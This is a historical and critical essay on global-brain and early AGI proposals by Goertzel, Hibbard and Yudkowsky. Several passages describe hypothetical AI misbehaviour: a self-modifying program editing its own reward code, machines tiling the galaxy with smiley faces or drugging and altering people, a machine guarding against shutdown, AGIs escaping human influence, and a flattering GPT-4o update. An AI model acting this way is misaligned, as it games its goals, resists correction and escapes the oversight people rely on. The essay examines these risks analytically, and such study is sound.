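Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early advocate of seed AI, complained in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, that people used the word "emergence" as if it were an explanation. He accepted that intelligence arises from the firing of neurons, but argued that saying it "emerges" from them adds nothing to saying it comes from them. In his view, the word doesn't explain how this happens or help anyone make new predictions.

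Some of the global brain literature comes close to circular reasoning. Mayer-Kress and Barczys wrote that higher abilities would emerge once the network was "sufficiently complex", with enough nodes, enough activity and connections of "the right kind". Without an independent way to recognise the right kind of connection, it could be identified only by whether those abilities emerged.

The word can still be useful even if it isn't an explanation. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed calling a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are arranged. The weight of a pile of buttons is not emergent, because it stays the same however the buttons are tied together. The giant cluster is emergent, because the same number of threads tied among only a few of the buttons would not produce it. Calling a property emergent is therefore a claim that could be false, and it gives researchers a reason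 to study the arrangement as well as the parts.

They still have to find the explanation, and the one for the giant cluster is a good example. The equation for S starts with a rule about single threads and predicts when the cluster will appear and how large it will be, which anyone can check by counting. Bollen and Heylighen's noun experiment also had explicit rules and a measurable result, though a much less exact one. Nobody at the workshop had a similar explanation of how a mind could emerge. De Rosnay's model explains why a network becomes connected, but his claim about consciousness doesn't follow from it.

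## Goertzel's plan for an AI program at the core of the internet

Goertzel didn't expect connections alone to produce a mind either. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1997, he argued that an intelligent system needs "clever organization" as well as clever parts. Expecting a mind to emerge from a web filled with software agents would be like expecting a brain from random pieces of cortex wired together. He thought a web mind might eventually arise without anyone trying to build one, but he had a design and wanted to build it sooner.

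Goertzel developed the design in two books, *Wild Computing* (1999), written between March 1997 and March 1999 and published online, and *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001), published in print with a 2002 copyright date. "Wild computing" was his name for large populations of agents that run and interact on the internet and together form one enormous computer. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) described the central program in more detail. His company, Webmind Inc., had closed a few weeks earlier, with a large part of the code written.

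### Intelligence and goals

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. This definition covers only behaviour, so it can apply to a network of computers as well as to a person. A program can meet it without seeming human, and Goertzel thought the Turing test, in which a program imitates a person in a text conversation, was no use as a guide for engineers. Pei Wang, the company's research director, had a related definition. He held that any real system has too little knowledge, time and memory for its tasks, and that intelligence is the ability to cope with this, partly by making guesses that may be wrong.

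Under Goertzel's definition, someone has to choose the goals. He listed six for the first version of Webmind: talk with people in simple English, learn their preferences and find information to suit them, communicate with other Webminds, write up its discoveries, monitor and adjust itself, and predict economic, political and consumer data. Heylighen expected the global brain's goals to come from its users, much as a market's do. Webmind would also serve its users, but only because its designers had made that one of its goals.

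### A mind made of small programs

Goertzel's theory of mind, the psynet model, starts with many small programs called actors. An actor can create, change or destroy other actors. (In the 1997 essay, Goertzel called them "magicians" because he likened these actions to casting spells.) Many actors look for patterns and create a new actor to represent each one they find.

Most actors soon disappear, so Goertzel had to explain how anything in the mind lasts. He proposed that some groups of actors keep recreating themselves. For example, A and B might together produce C, while B and C produce A, and A and C produce B. Each actor may be short-lived, but the group survives. In the psynet model, a thought or a feeling is such a self-sustaining group that is also of some use to the mind's goals.

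These groups form a network that, like a library catalogue, connects each topic both to related topics and to broader and narrower ones. Actors pass attention along the connections, much as activation spreads in Heylighen and Bollen's plan. In that plan, however, web pages were passive and only the links between them changed, while Goertzel wanted the pages themselves to become actors that searched for their own connections.

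In the model, a mind needs to reason because no system can store everything. It keeps the pattern "birds fly" and forgets most of the birds it has seen. If it remembered every bird, it could look up whether any had ever fallen. Instead, it has to reason that birds fly and flying things can fall, so birds can fall.

Goertzel acknowledged in the essay that nobody had definitively demonstrated the model, though he thought it was consistent with everything known about the mind. That consistency is weaker support than it sounds, because a theory meant to cover brains, computers and the whole web has to be very general. He conceded that the model rarely gave enough information to solve a particular problem about a particular mind. In *Mind as Network and Emergence*, Goertzel (1999) also accepted that intelligence would not emerge from the internet in quite the way it emerges from the brain.

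### Why use the internet?

Goertzel's main reason for using the internet was computing power. In the 1997 essay he wrote that the best computers were nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain, but that all the computers on the web together had enough power for human-level intelligence.

He also thought it was pointless to build one huge machine. Suppose engineers start in 1996 to wire together 100,000 of the best chips, and need three years to finish. If chips double in speed every 18 months, then after t years the machine is worth

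100,000 / 2^(t/1.5)

of the best chips then available. That is 25,000 when the machine is ready in 1999 and only about 6,000 by 2002. The internet doesn't have this problem, because its users replace their computers all the time.

The arithmetic is right, but companies proved willing to pay for machines that soon become obsolete, and they learned to build such machines much faster. In 2024 the company xAI built one with 100,000 chips in about four months. Large neural networks are hard to train on scattered home computers, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and home connections are slow.

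In Goertzel's first design, individual websites would run the software and become "MindSites". Each would keep a rough model of what the others contained, so it could search the right ones for links. It would also use their requests to work out how it appeared to them. Goertzel's own site had academic papers, science fiction and pages about the actress Julie Delpy, so it would look different to a psychology site than to a Delpy fan site. He thought these different images would give a site a self, or several "subselves".

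### The parts and how they fit

By 2001 the plan had become more centralised. Clusters of powerful servers would do most of the thinking, and each cluster would be a separate mind. Goertzel expected some to be Webminds and others to be different AI systems. Together they would "drive" the whole internet.

| Part | Where it would run | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Webmind | Clusters of powerful servers | Reason, converse and hand out work |
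| Webworld | Thousands or even millions of ordinary computers | Work on slow learning problems in the background |
| Commercial servers | Companies | Handle sales and stock, with advice from the AI servers |
| Simple clients | Users' computers | Give access to the network without adding any intelligence |

In Webmind, nodes stood for texts, concepts, series of numbers and procedures, and links stood for the relationships between them. There were about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. Activation spread along the links and helped determine each node's importance, and more important nodes got more processor time. Other processes drew logical conclusions, split or merged nodes to make new concepts, and deleted whatever was no longer useful.

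The most demanding task was learning new procedures. Webmind would combine and mutate procedures that had worked for similar goals and keep the ones that did best. This would take an enormous number of trials, but the results were not urgent, so Webworld could run them on other people's computers.

Suppose a bookshop wants to forecast its sales. Its server sends a request to Webmind, which has no good method for this. Webmind sends the problem to Webworld, where thousands of home computers try variations overnight and return the best method. Webmind then makes the forecast and keeps the method for the next shop that requests a forecast.

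The AI systems would need a common language for this. Goertzel's team designed one called KNOW, along with a message format, the Agent Interaction Protocol. In KNOW, "John gives the book to Mary" becomes three statements: John gives Mary an object called book1, book1 is a book, and John is the author of book1. (The English sentence doesn't say that John wrote the book, and Goertzel doesn't explain where this came from.)

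The team also planned to write everyday facts into Webmind by hand in KNOW. The Cyc project had tried to create common sense this way, and Heylighen thought its failure showed why the web was a better source. Goertzel relied on this method less than Cyc did. He said hand-written knowledge could only supplement experience, and that people would have to teach "Baby Webmind" much as they teach a child.

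At the 2001 workshop, Goertzel proposed that an advanced AI system could serve as an engineered global workspace for the internet. Heylighen saw no particular need for this kind of central bottleneck.

Goertzel admitted that the existing version was probably too slow and used too much memory to run all the code written for its core, so the team had not tested all of the processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. This is a serious gap because, under the psynet model, intelligence should come from the parts working together, which the team had only partly tested.

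Carl Henning Reschke, in a review also titled *Creating Internet Intelligence*, found the book insightful and easy to read, though some parts seemed "stuck together". This may be because many chapters of the online version had begun as separate articles. His main criticism was that Goertzel often alluded to evolution but never discussed it properly. A network of adaptive agents will evolve, and Reschke wanted to know what would happen when programs, or whole software "brains", merged.

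The criticism matters for safety as well as engineering. If agents survive by attracting computing time, the successful ones may be good at little else. Goertzel had seen something similar in his own simulation, where agents did not use their more intelligent options because simpler behaviour was enough.

### From clever programs to a thinking network

Goertzel expected two more metasystem transitions. In the first, the AI programs of websites, companies, governments and individual users would interact so intensively that they became something between a society and a single mind. Buyers and sellers would negotiate directly through their programs, and the traditional economy would be "dead". People would use this global web mind but would not be part of it. Goertzel couldn't really tell how long this would take, but he bet on no more than ten years.

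In the second transition, people would join the web mind. Every appliance would be online, and an AI system would take each thought that people expressed, develop it and connect it with other people's thoughts. In the earlier essay, Goertzel had predicted that people would eventually fuse with the web physically, perhaps through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers, though he called this an optimistic speculation.

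He also gave a test for the first transition. The internet would be a mind when the best way to explain any part of it was to refer to the whole, just as the behaviour of a cell in an animal is easiest to explain by what the animal is doing. The internet of 2001 was like a puddle of paramecia, whose behaviour is easiest to explain one cell at a time.

This is clearer than most of what the workshop offered on the subject, but it isn't enough to show that something is a mind. The price of wheat in one town is also easiest to explain by referring to the world market, which isn't a mind.

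Goertzel lost the bet. In the IEET interview ten years later, he still said the decisive change would come in the next few decades, "possibly sooner!"

### A program that rewrites itself

Goertzel also expected Webmind to improve its own code. Somebody would first build a fairly intelligent program that people could teach and talk to, and people would then teach it about programming. It would write and improve simple programs until it had enough experience to start on itself. He allowed up to two years for the first working version and another couple of years before it could rewrite itself. Its rise to superhuman intelligence would then take a few years, "not minutes".

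Webmind was already meant to learn procedures, and its own code was a very large procedure. But the team had found that even small procedures were hard to learn. Webmind would also have to understand its code, which was written in Java. For this, Goertzel turned to the Java supercompiler, a tool that Turchin and his colleagues were developing. It could translate a program into a kind of map of the states the program might pass through.

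This part makes the plan a hybrid of design and emergence. Engineers would design the actors, the basic goals and the overall structure. A mind would emerge when everything ran together, and it would then take over the engineering. As Goertzel understood them, advocates of seed AI such as Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to begin earlier, to produce a fairly intelligent program. He couldn't see how this would work, because a program simple enough to rewrite itself easily is not intelligent, and waiting for it to become so would be like repeating the evolution of life.

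### Risk and the fate of individuals

The 2001 article ends with Goertzel's answers to common complaints that Webmind had too many parameters, too little computing power, or no eyes and ears. He listed no complaint that it might be dangerous. He mentioned Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, which is meant to stay good for people while it improves itself, but he described no similar safeguard of his own.

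Webmind's first goal, which would guide its learning, was to be happy. Its happiness would rise when the people talking to it were happy, when it discovered something interesting, and when somebody clicked a reward button. Goertzel planned to change this definition by hand as the program matured. This may be a sensible way to teach a simple program, but it offers little protection from one that can edit its own code. Such a program could make itself happier by changing the code that calculates happiness instead of by pleasing people.

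Goertzel had discussed the larger dangers in the 1997 essay. Peter Russell had asked the Global Brain Group's mailing list whether the global brain would be sane or insane, and compared modern civilisation to a cancer that kills its host. Goertzel replied that a global brain would be sane if its parts understood each other. He regarded this as an engineering problem, and thought that people and AI agents could repair any insanity as they noticed it. He worried more that the most profitable web mind might not be the sanest one.

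The worry about profit was a good one, but Goertzel's definition of sanity has an important gap, because the parts of a system can understand each other perfectly and still do terrible things to everybody else.

Paulo Garrido, writing on another mailing list, went much further than Russell. He argued that if society became an organism with a brain of its own, people should probably kill it, because society is only worth having if it gives individuals more power and freedom. Goertzel found this "somewhat paranoid" but took the fear behind it seriously. He admitted that technology often takes something away, and remembered how he had liked talking to the owners of corner shops as a child, before computerised chains replaced the shops. He expected the global brain to be good in some ways and bad in others.

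Above all, Goertzel expected the global brain to be unstoppable. He claimed that people can never resist progress or permanently reverse it, and that history had no major exceptions. But there are exceptions, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They were cheap and useful, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and industry has almost entirely stopped making them. Even if nobody could stop the global brain, that wouldn't make it safe.

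In the printed book, Goertzel wrote that the global brain would make the human race "as we know it" obsolete and replace it with a more flexible and powerful order of being. He doesn't seem to have meant this as a warning.

### The argument with Heylighen in 2011

By 2011 people were using the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. In 1997 Goertzel had thought the first such machine would need the whole web, but by 2011 he expected it to run on a fairly small network of computers and use the rest of the internet only as a background resource.

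Heylighen told Goertzel in the IEET interview that he thought the background resource was the important part, meaning the internet's contact with the world as well as its stored knowledge. He followed the school of cognitive science that holds that intelligence develops only through constant interaction with a complex, changing environment. The more information passes back and forth, the more problems a system can solve. The only practical way he saw to maximise this exchange was to use every available sensor and means of acting on the world, which meant billions of people with smartphones as well as devices built into their surroundings. An AGI would therefore have to extend its "feelers" into every part of the global brain.

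The strength of this argument depends on the problem. Without the network, a system would be nearly useless for stopping an epidemic, because it would need to know who is ill in thousands of towns. It needs almost no such information to prove a theorem or improve a program, because it can check its own work. Improving programs is the ability that matters most for Goertzel's scenario.

Goertzel agreed that an AGI would start out closely tied to the network, but he saw the global brain as an incubator. AGIs would use it to begin learning and improving themselves, come to dominate it, and then in some cases leave it and everything human behind. He thought history would probably split at that point, with AIs that stayed connected to people advancing at a relatively modest pace, because people can absorb only so much change, and those that left advancing at a speed and in a direction that ordinary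 humans could not understand.

Heylighen expected less dramatic progress towards the global brain. He thought it would follow an S-curve, with nearly exponential growth at first, then steady growth and finally a halt. He suspected that the steady phase had already begun around 2000, because people were too overwhelmed by change to innovate any faster, but he admitted that this was a very subjective impression. This human limit also wouldn't apply to an AGI that did its own research, since it would not have to wait for people to catch up.

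Heylighen's point about sensors is a good reason to expect an AGI to stay connected while it works on human problems, but it doesn't show that the AGI would keep caring about those problems or that it couldn't build its own sensors.

### Linking AGI to the global brain for safety

If AGIs might eventually leave, what they learn beforehand matters a great deal. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, had already suggested that a global brain "mindplex", a mind made up of other minds, might act as steward of the Singularity. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who worked together on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, made more practical suggestions in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought nobody could guarantee that an advanced AGI would behave well, but believed people could improve the odds. Their fifth suggestion was to link AGI tightly to the global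 brain.

Goertzel and Pitt were most worried about an AGI that rewrote itself in isolation. An AGI that kept consulting people and other AGIs as it changed would presumably be less likely to develop in a direction nobody wanted. They noted the irony that this approach is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", a common proposal to keep an AGI largely cut off from the outside world.

The link would also help people teach an AGI. It could control characters in online games and virtual worlds, where many people would react to its behaviour at once. Goertzel and Pitt suggested giving more weight to characters who seemed socially accepted, for instance because other players often returned to them. People could also use the internet to work out which values they shared, and AGI designers could build those values into the system's main goals. The New Zealand police had done something a little like this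 in 2007, when they let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

There are good reasons for this. A small team can easily mistake its own values for everybody's, and an AGI that deals with millions of people will run into situations its designers never thought of.

But the public isn't always a good teacher. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and had to withdraw it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Approval is also a poor measure of ethics. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, after the company had begun using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Goertzel and Pitt's measure of social acceptance has the same weakness, since players may keep coming back to a character who tells them what they want to hear.

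Goertzel and Pitt recognised that the internet of 2012 was badly suited to finding shared values. People mostly talked to those who agreed with them, search engines showed them what they already liked, and it was hard to say much in a 140-character tweet. Goertzel and Pitt wanted long, moderated discussions between people with very different views, modelled on the meetings in which South Africans from opposing sides had imagined possible futures in detail as apartheid ended. They aimed for a "conceptual blend" in which everyone could recognise enough of their own position, rather than just an average of everyone's views. Yudkowsky had proposed that a program should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but Goertzel and Pitt preferred to let people work it out themselves.

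*Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* supports this emphasis on dialogue. It argues that mainstream ethical theories are a poor basis for friendly AGI because they look for universal and absolute answers, and that conflict resolution and negotiation would be more useful.

These discussions would have to produce results before anyone built a powerful AGI, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that hardware and software attracted far more money. They also suggested that an AGI could moderate the discussions. But a moderator decides who speaks and how to summarise what they said, so the AGI would influence the choice of its own goals.

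Connecting people to an AGI carries a risk, because the channels through which they influence it also let it influence them. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that this would fail if one of them suddenly became much more powerful than the rest. Schneider (2024), in *The Emergence of Planetary-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI services from different companies might organise themselves into a larger system that nobody understands, even if no single service had gone wrong.

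The most basic difficulty is that the proposal only works if designers give the AGI a strong motivation to consult others before changing itself. Goertzel and Pitt accepted this, and also that consulting might slow the AGI down. A less careful competitor could leave out the motivation and get ahead. An AGI that can rewrite its own code might also remove the motivation, unless it already cared enough about people's opinions to keep it.

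## Hibbard's argument that machines would dominate the network

Goertzel expected AI to dominate the global brain because it would become more intelligent than people. Bill Hibbard, a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reached a similar conclusion mainly by considering the number of connections between minds. In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, his paper for the 2001 workshop, he argued that a person can keep up with only so many others, so a growing network of minds will eventually need machines as its largest nodes. Those machines' values would then influence the network more than any person's.

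### From mouse brains to the world population

Hibbard started with the diameter of a network, by which he meant the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. Mathematicians usually use the word for the longest such route. If every node links to every other, the average is always 1. If N nodes are arranged in a line and each links only to its neighbours, it is (N + 1)/3. If the 6.1 billion people alive in 2001 were linked in this way, they would be about 2 billion steps apart on average.

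Most real networks are far more compact, because their links lead in many directions. If each person knows k others, one step reaches k people, two steps reach at most about k², and d steps reach at most about kᵈ. To reach all N people, kᵈ has to equal N, which gives

d = log N / log k

Hibbard estimated that a person can know about 200 people well. Four steps then reach 1.6 billion people, and five reach 320 billion. The formula gives a distance of 4.3 for a population of 6.1 billion. This is a minimum, because people's friends often know one another, so each step reaches fewer new people than the formula assumes. Hibbard used the popular figure of six for the real distance.

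Brains are more tightly connected. According to research Hibbard cited, the average distance between neurons is about 2.6 connections in mammals from mice to whales, even though the largest of these brains have about 10,000 times the volume of the smallest. The distance stays about the same because neurons in larger brains have more connections. Hibbard thought brains were this tightly connected because of how they learn. Neurons can't store enough information to allow for a delay, so feedback has to reach them while the stimulus is still present.

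A few web pages can collect enormous numbers of links, but people can't add connections this way because they have limited time and can follow only one or two conversations at once. To bring the distance down to 2.6, each of the 6.1 billion people would have to know about 5,800 others. Spending one hour a year with each of them would take nearly 16 hours a day.

A machine that could talk to everybody at once would solve the problem, because any two people would then be connected through it in two steps.

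| Network | Links per person | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1 billion people | 200 | 4.3 |
| 61 billion people | 200 | 4.7 |
| 6.1 billion people | 5,800 | 2.6 |
| 61 billion people | 14,000 | 2.6 |
| 6.1 billion people and a server that knows them all | 200, plus the server | 2.0 |

Hibbard also expected this server to have few rivals. He relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network with twice as many users is worth four times as much, because n users can form about n²/2 pairs. If one server had 60% of all users and another had 40%, the first would be worth 2.25 times as much, and a newcomer would find 1.5 times as many people there. He also thought people would have intimate relationships with their servers and so would not want many. He suspected most people would use only one.

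Hibbard expected such a server to be great at matchmaking, and so good at predicting share prices that the stock market would disappear. He also hoped it would reduce xenophobia, since people who trusted the same machine might distrust each other less.

### Problems with the 2.6

The target of 2.6 rests on an analogy with mammal brains, and because all mammals inherited the same basic kind of brain, the constant may only be a fact about mammals. Hibbard's reason for it was that a small diameter makes learning efficient. In his abstract on Principia Cybernetica Web he mentioned only "some evidence" for this, but in the full paper he called a small diameter necessary and cited a personal communication from the physicist John Hopfield.

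A bigger problem is that the distance grows very slowly. If each person has 200 links, multiplying the population by ten adds only about 0.4 steps, and an average of six steps would require 64 trillion people. Hibbard recognised that people, unlike neurons, can use their memory to allow for delayed feedback, but argued that a network growing without limit would eventually need more memory than humans have. That is correct, but the Earth's population won't grow without limit, and with 10 billion people the formula still gives a distance below 4.4.

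Facebook later provided a real network to compare with the formula. In 2011 it had 721 million users with about 190 friends each. The formula predicts that two such users would be 3.9 steps apart on average, and researchers measured 4.7. By 2016 Facebook had 1.6 billion users, and the average distance had fallen slightly, to 4.6. A network of people can therefore more than double in size without the distance between them growing. Most Facebook friends don't know each other well, but Hibbard's formula counts links regardless of their strength, and weak links shorten routes too.

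The number of steps also matters less than the time they take. If each person takes a day to pass on a message, four steps take four days, while a signal gets from one neuron to the next in a few thousandths of a second. A machine can answer in seconds, which gives Hibbard's conclusion some support, but for a different reason. People would rely on machines for their speed, even in a network that had stopped growing.

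The largest nodes don't have to be intelligent. Hibbard's own example was Google, which brought web pages closer together by linking to a large share of them. A telephone exchange puts all its subscribers two steps apart without influencing what they talk about. So the argument from distance is a reason to expect machines at the centre of the network, but not to expect them to have goals or impose them on anyone. Hibbard needed his separate prediction that people would build intelligent machines and put them at the centre to support that conclusion.

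### Machines that love everyone

Hibbard thought that any mind that learns needs values to determine which results count as good. If the global brain were only an extension of human society, it would work best with values from many individuals, since decentralised societies had proved more stable and efficient in the twentieth century. In that case, rich liberal democracies might already be as close to a global brain as people could get. But he thought large machines would have more influence than people over the network's goals. Heylighen expected these goals to emerge from users' demands, as in a market, whereas Hibbard wanted engineers to design them.

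Hibbard saw this as an opportunity as well as a danger, because machines can be built without the selfishness that evolution gave people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed machines whose basic emotion was unconditional love for all humans. He preferred this to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, because laws are always ambiguous and he did not want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

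The first step was to train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The more complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions would count as rewards too.

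Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number, such as the average. Suppose three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, for an average of 6. If the third person dies, the average rises to 8.5, so a machine trying to maximize it has a reason to let that person die. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

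Hibbard wanted the machines to have no values in their own interest. He didn't even want them to enjoy human company, in case they forced it on people, so they would be rewarded only if people wanted to be with them. But a machine that doesn't value its own survival can still have a reason to protect itself, because it can't make anyone happy after it has been switched off.

Like Bill Joy, Hibbard doubted that democracies would ban intelligent machines, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He thought voters would accept regulation of the machines' values, much as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He saw companies and governments as the main threat, because they would have motives to build machines that served their own interests. In the workshop paper, he called on the Global Brain Group to educate the public about this, and in *The Ethics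 and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) he called for a broad political movement.

Regulating values is much harder than regulating cars. Hibbard expected people to understand a superintelligent machine about as well as their pets understand them, so inspectors would have to check its values while it was still fairly simple. Yudkowsky thought a dangerous machine would pass that inspection.

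### The argument about smiley faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a machine with Hibbard's values could satisfy them by drugging people or by making quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins, and that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to do this. Hibbard (2003) replied in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind looks beyond immediate rewards. He argued that such a mind would learn that people's long-term happiness depends on things such as family, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. He said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

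The example doesn't really help him. He would reject the recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. Yudkowsky was asking about a machine whose designers had made it care only about the sound.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's column as an example of failure and asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. The later essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* describes this as probably the majority view among lay people.

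In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that the machine could tell them apart but doubted that it would classify them the way Hibbard wanted. A photograph carries no label showing whether it is a good example of happiness, so the machine has to work out a rule from the examples people give it, and many rules fit the same examples.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he admitted might not be true. The US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. All the researchers' photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

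A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for recognising smiles labels each image as a smile or not, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining rules, but 100 examples still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 100). The way the machine generalises determines which of these it learns, and more computing power doesn't make it learn the one its designers intended.

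Hibbard had already changed his proposal. In his first email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) quoted a 2004 version in which the machine would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward, and use what it learned to guide its behaviour. In a second email, Hibbard (2006) rejected his earlier idea of permanently fixing how the machine recognises happiness. He also asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger design that would count dead people as maximally unhappy. In the example above, the scores after the third person's death would be 9, 8 and 0, and the average would fall to 5.7. This removes the machine's reason to let unhappy people die, but it also gives the machine a reason to keep people alive when they are suffering and want to die.

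Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. If agreement was the reward, he argued, the machine could make tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!" In his first email (2006), he had explained why people would not be able to correct the machine in time. A young machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that such faces don't count. Once it can make them, it makes far too many for people's frowns to outweigh.

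In the last email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree on most classifications, which is how they understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to make the same classifications. He has turned out to be largely right, since the language models of 2026 can easily explain why a smiley face is not a happy person.

But an AI can understand what people mean without being motivated by it. The flattering version of GPT-4o could have explained why flattery can be harmful, but it flattered people anyway. Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces was an extreme example of a problem that also occurs in ordinary products.

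In April 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard still thought it reasonable to expect very intelligent machines to learn what people value. That September, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he admitted that a machine built on his principle would change people to make them easier to satisfy. Even a machine that recognised satisfaction perfectly could do this, because the altered people really would be satisfied.

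He called this the "true error" and declared the smiley face argument moot. That seems a little ungenerous to Yudkowsky, whose 2003 objection about drugging people was already close to it.

### One assistant for everyone?

Hibbard thought in 2001 that people would develop intelligent machines within about 100 years. By 2026, OpenAI's AI service had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's assistant had more than a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

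These figures confirm that a machine can have far more connections than a person. No person could talk with a billion people in a month, let alone with many of them at once.

These figures are much weaker evidence for one server that everybody uses. OpenAI appears to be ahead, because its weekly users also count as monthly users, so its monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion. But a second company has also passed a billion monthly users, and many people probably appear in both totals. The Gemini figure is little evidence of how attached people are to the app, since it counts someone who tries it once a month the same as someone who confides in it every night. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributes most of Gemini's adoption to installation on Android devices.

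Time spent is a better measure of a close relationship, and by that measure the market looks more concentrated. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. If so, Hibbard's guess that most people would settle on one server may be closer to the truth than the user counts suggest. But OpenAI was describing its own product, and the figure does not show how many people use only one assistant.

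Even a complete monopoly would not necessarily bring people closer together. Hibbard's distance of 2.0 requires information to pass from one person to another through the server, but ChatGPT normally handles each user's conversation separately. It doesn't introduce two strangers who tell it about the same problem. Companies may train later models on conversations, but this is a slow and very indirect way for one user to reach another.

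This also weakens the case for a monopoly. A telephone becomes more useful when more people have one, but a new ChatGPT user does little for existing users, so Metcalfe's law hardly applies. A large company can still gain an advantage from more data, more money and a familiar name, but a smaller rival's assistant can be useful even to its first customer.

Hibbard's warning about companies depends much less on his arithmetic. A firm that runs an assistant for a billion people can influence them whether the average distance between them in the network is 2 or 4.3. It also has commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI reported that an advertising trial reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. Advertising gives an assistant's owner an interest in what people buy as well as in whether they are happy, though it doesn't prove that the assistant has selfish values.

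Hibbard was still trying to educate the public about such motives in 2023, when he wrote an article calling for AI on the internet to be transparent. He reports on his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected it.

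## Seed AI: the designed alternative and its different safety problem

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to give a machine good values, but they agreed that its designers would have to do it. Hibbard had in mind a machine at the centre of a network of people, whereas Yudkowsky expected a single program to improve itself so fast that the rest of the network would hardly matter.

Yudkowsky called such a program a seed AI. On the Extropians mailing list in November 1999, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) assumes that such a program will enhance itself until it "can decide what to do next".

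Yudkowsky wanted to build a mind in stages rather than put parts together and hope for one. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a mailing-list post named after his longer work *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, he wanted each part to work in isolation first. All the parts would then produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had planned and which was "not spontaneous or emergent in any way". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

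In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and Friendliness the last 10%. He gave Friendliness a small share even though he thought humanity's future depended on it. His reasons are in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which Goertzel praised as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to build only a framework, and the AI to learn most of what it needed to know about right and wrong.

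### A mind by accident

Yudkowsky did not rule out a mind arising on a network without a designer. He thought more computing power would make AI easier to build, so less and less clever people could do it. With a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, somebody might create an AI by accident.

He came back to this when he argued against Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. If most countries banned AI, Yudkowsky wrote, faster computers would bring it within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker in a basement, and would finally make possible "completely accidental, emergent intelligence". He therefore saw an accidental mind as the last possibility, after everyone trying to build one had failed or held back. De Rosnay had expected such a mind to come from more links and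 users, while Yudkowsky attributed it to more computing power, but neither explained how it would happen.

Yudkowsky also argued that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but not to work out how to make it friendly. The longer people wait, the more of them will be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. An accidental mind would be the extreme case, because nobody would have thought about its goals. He concluded that it would be best to create a Friendly AI shortly after AI first became feasible. His conclusion assumes that people learn little about safety while they wait. If they learn a lot, for example by studying weaker systems, waiting may be better.

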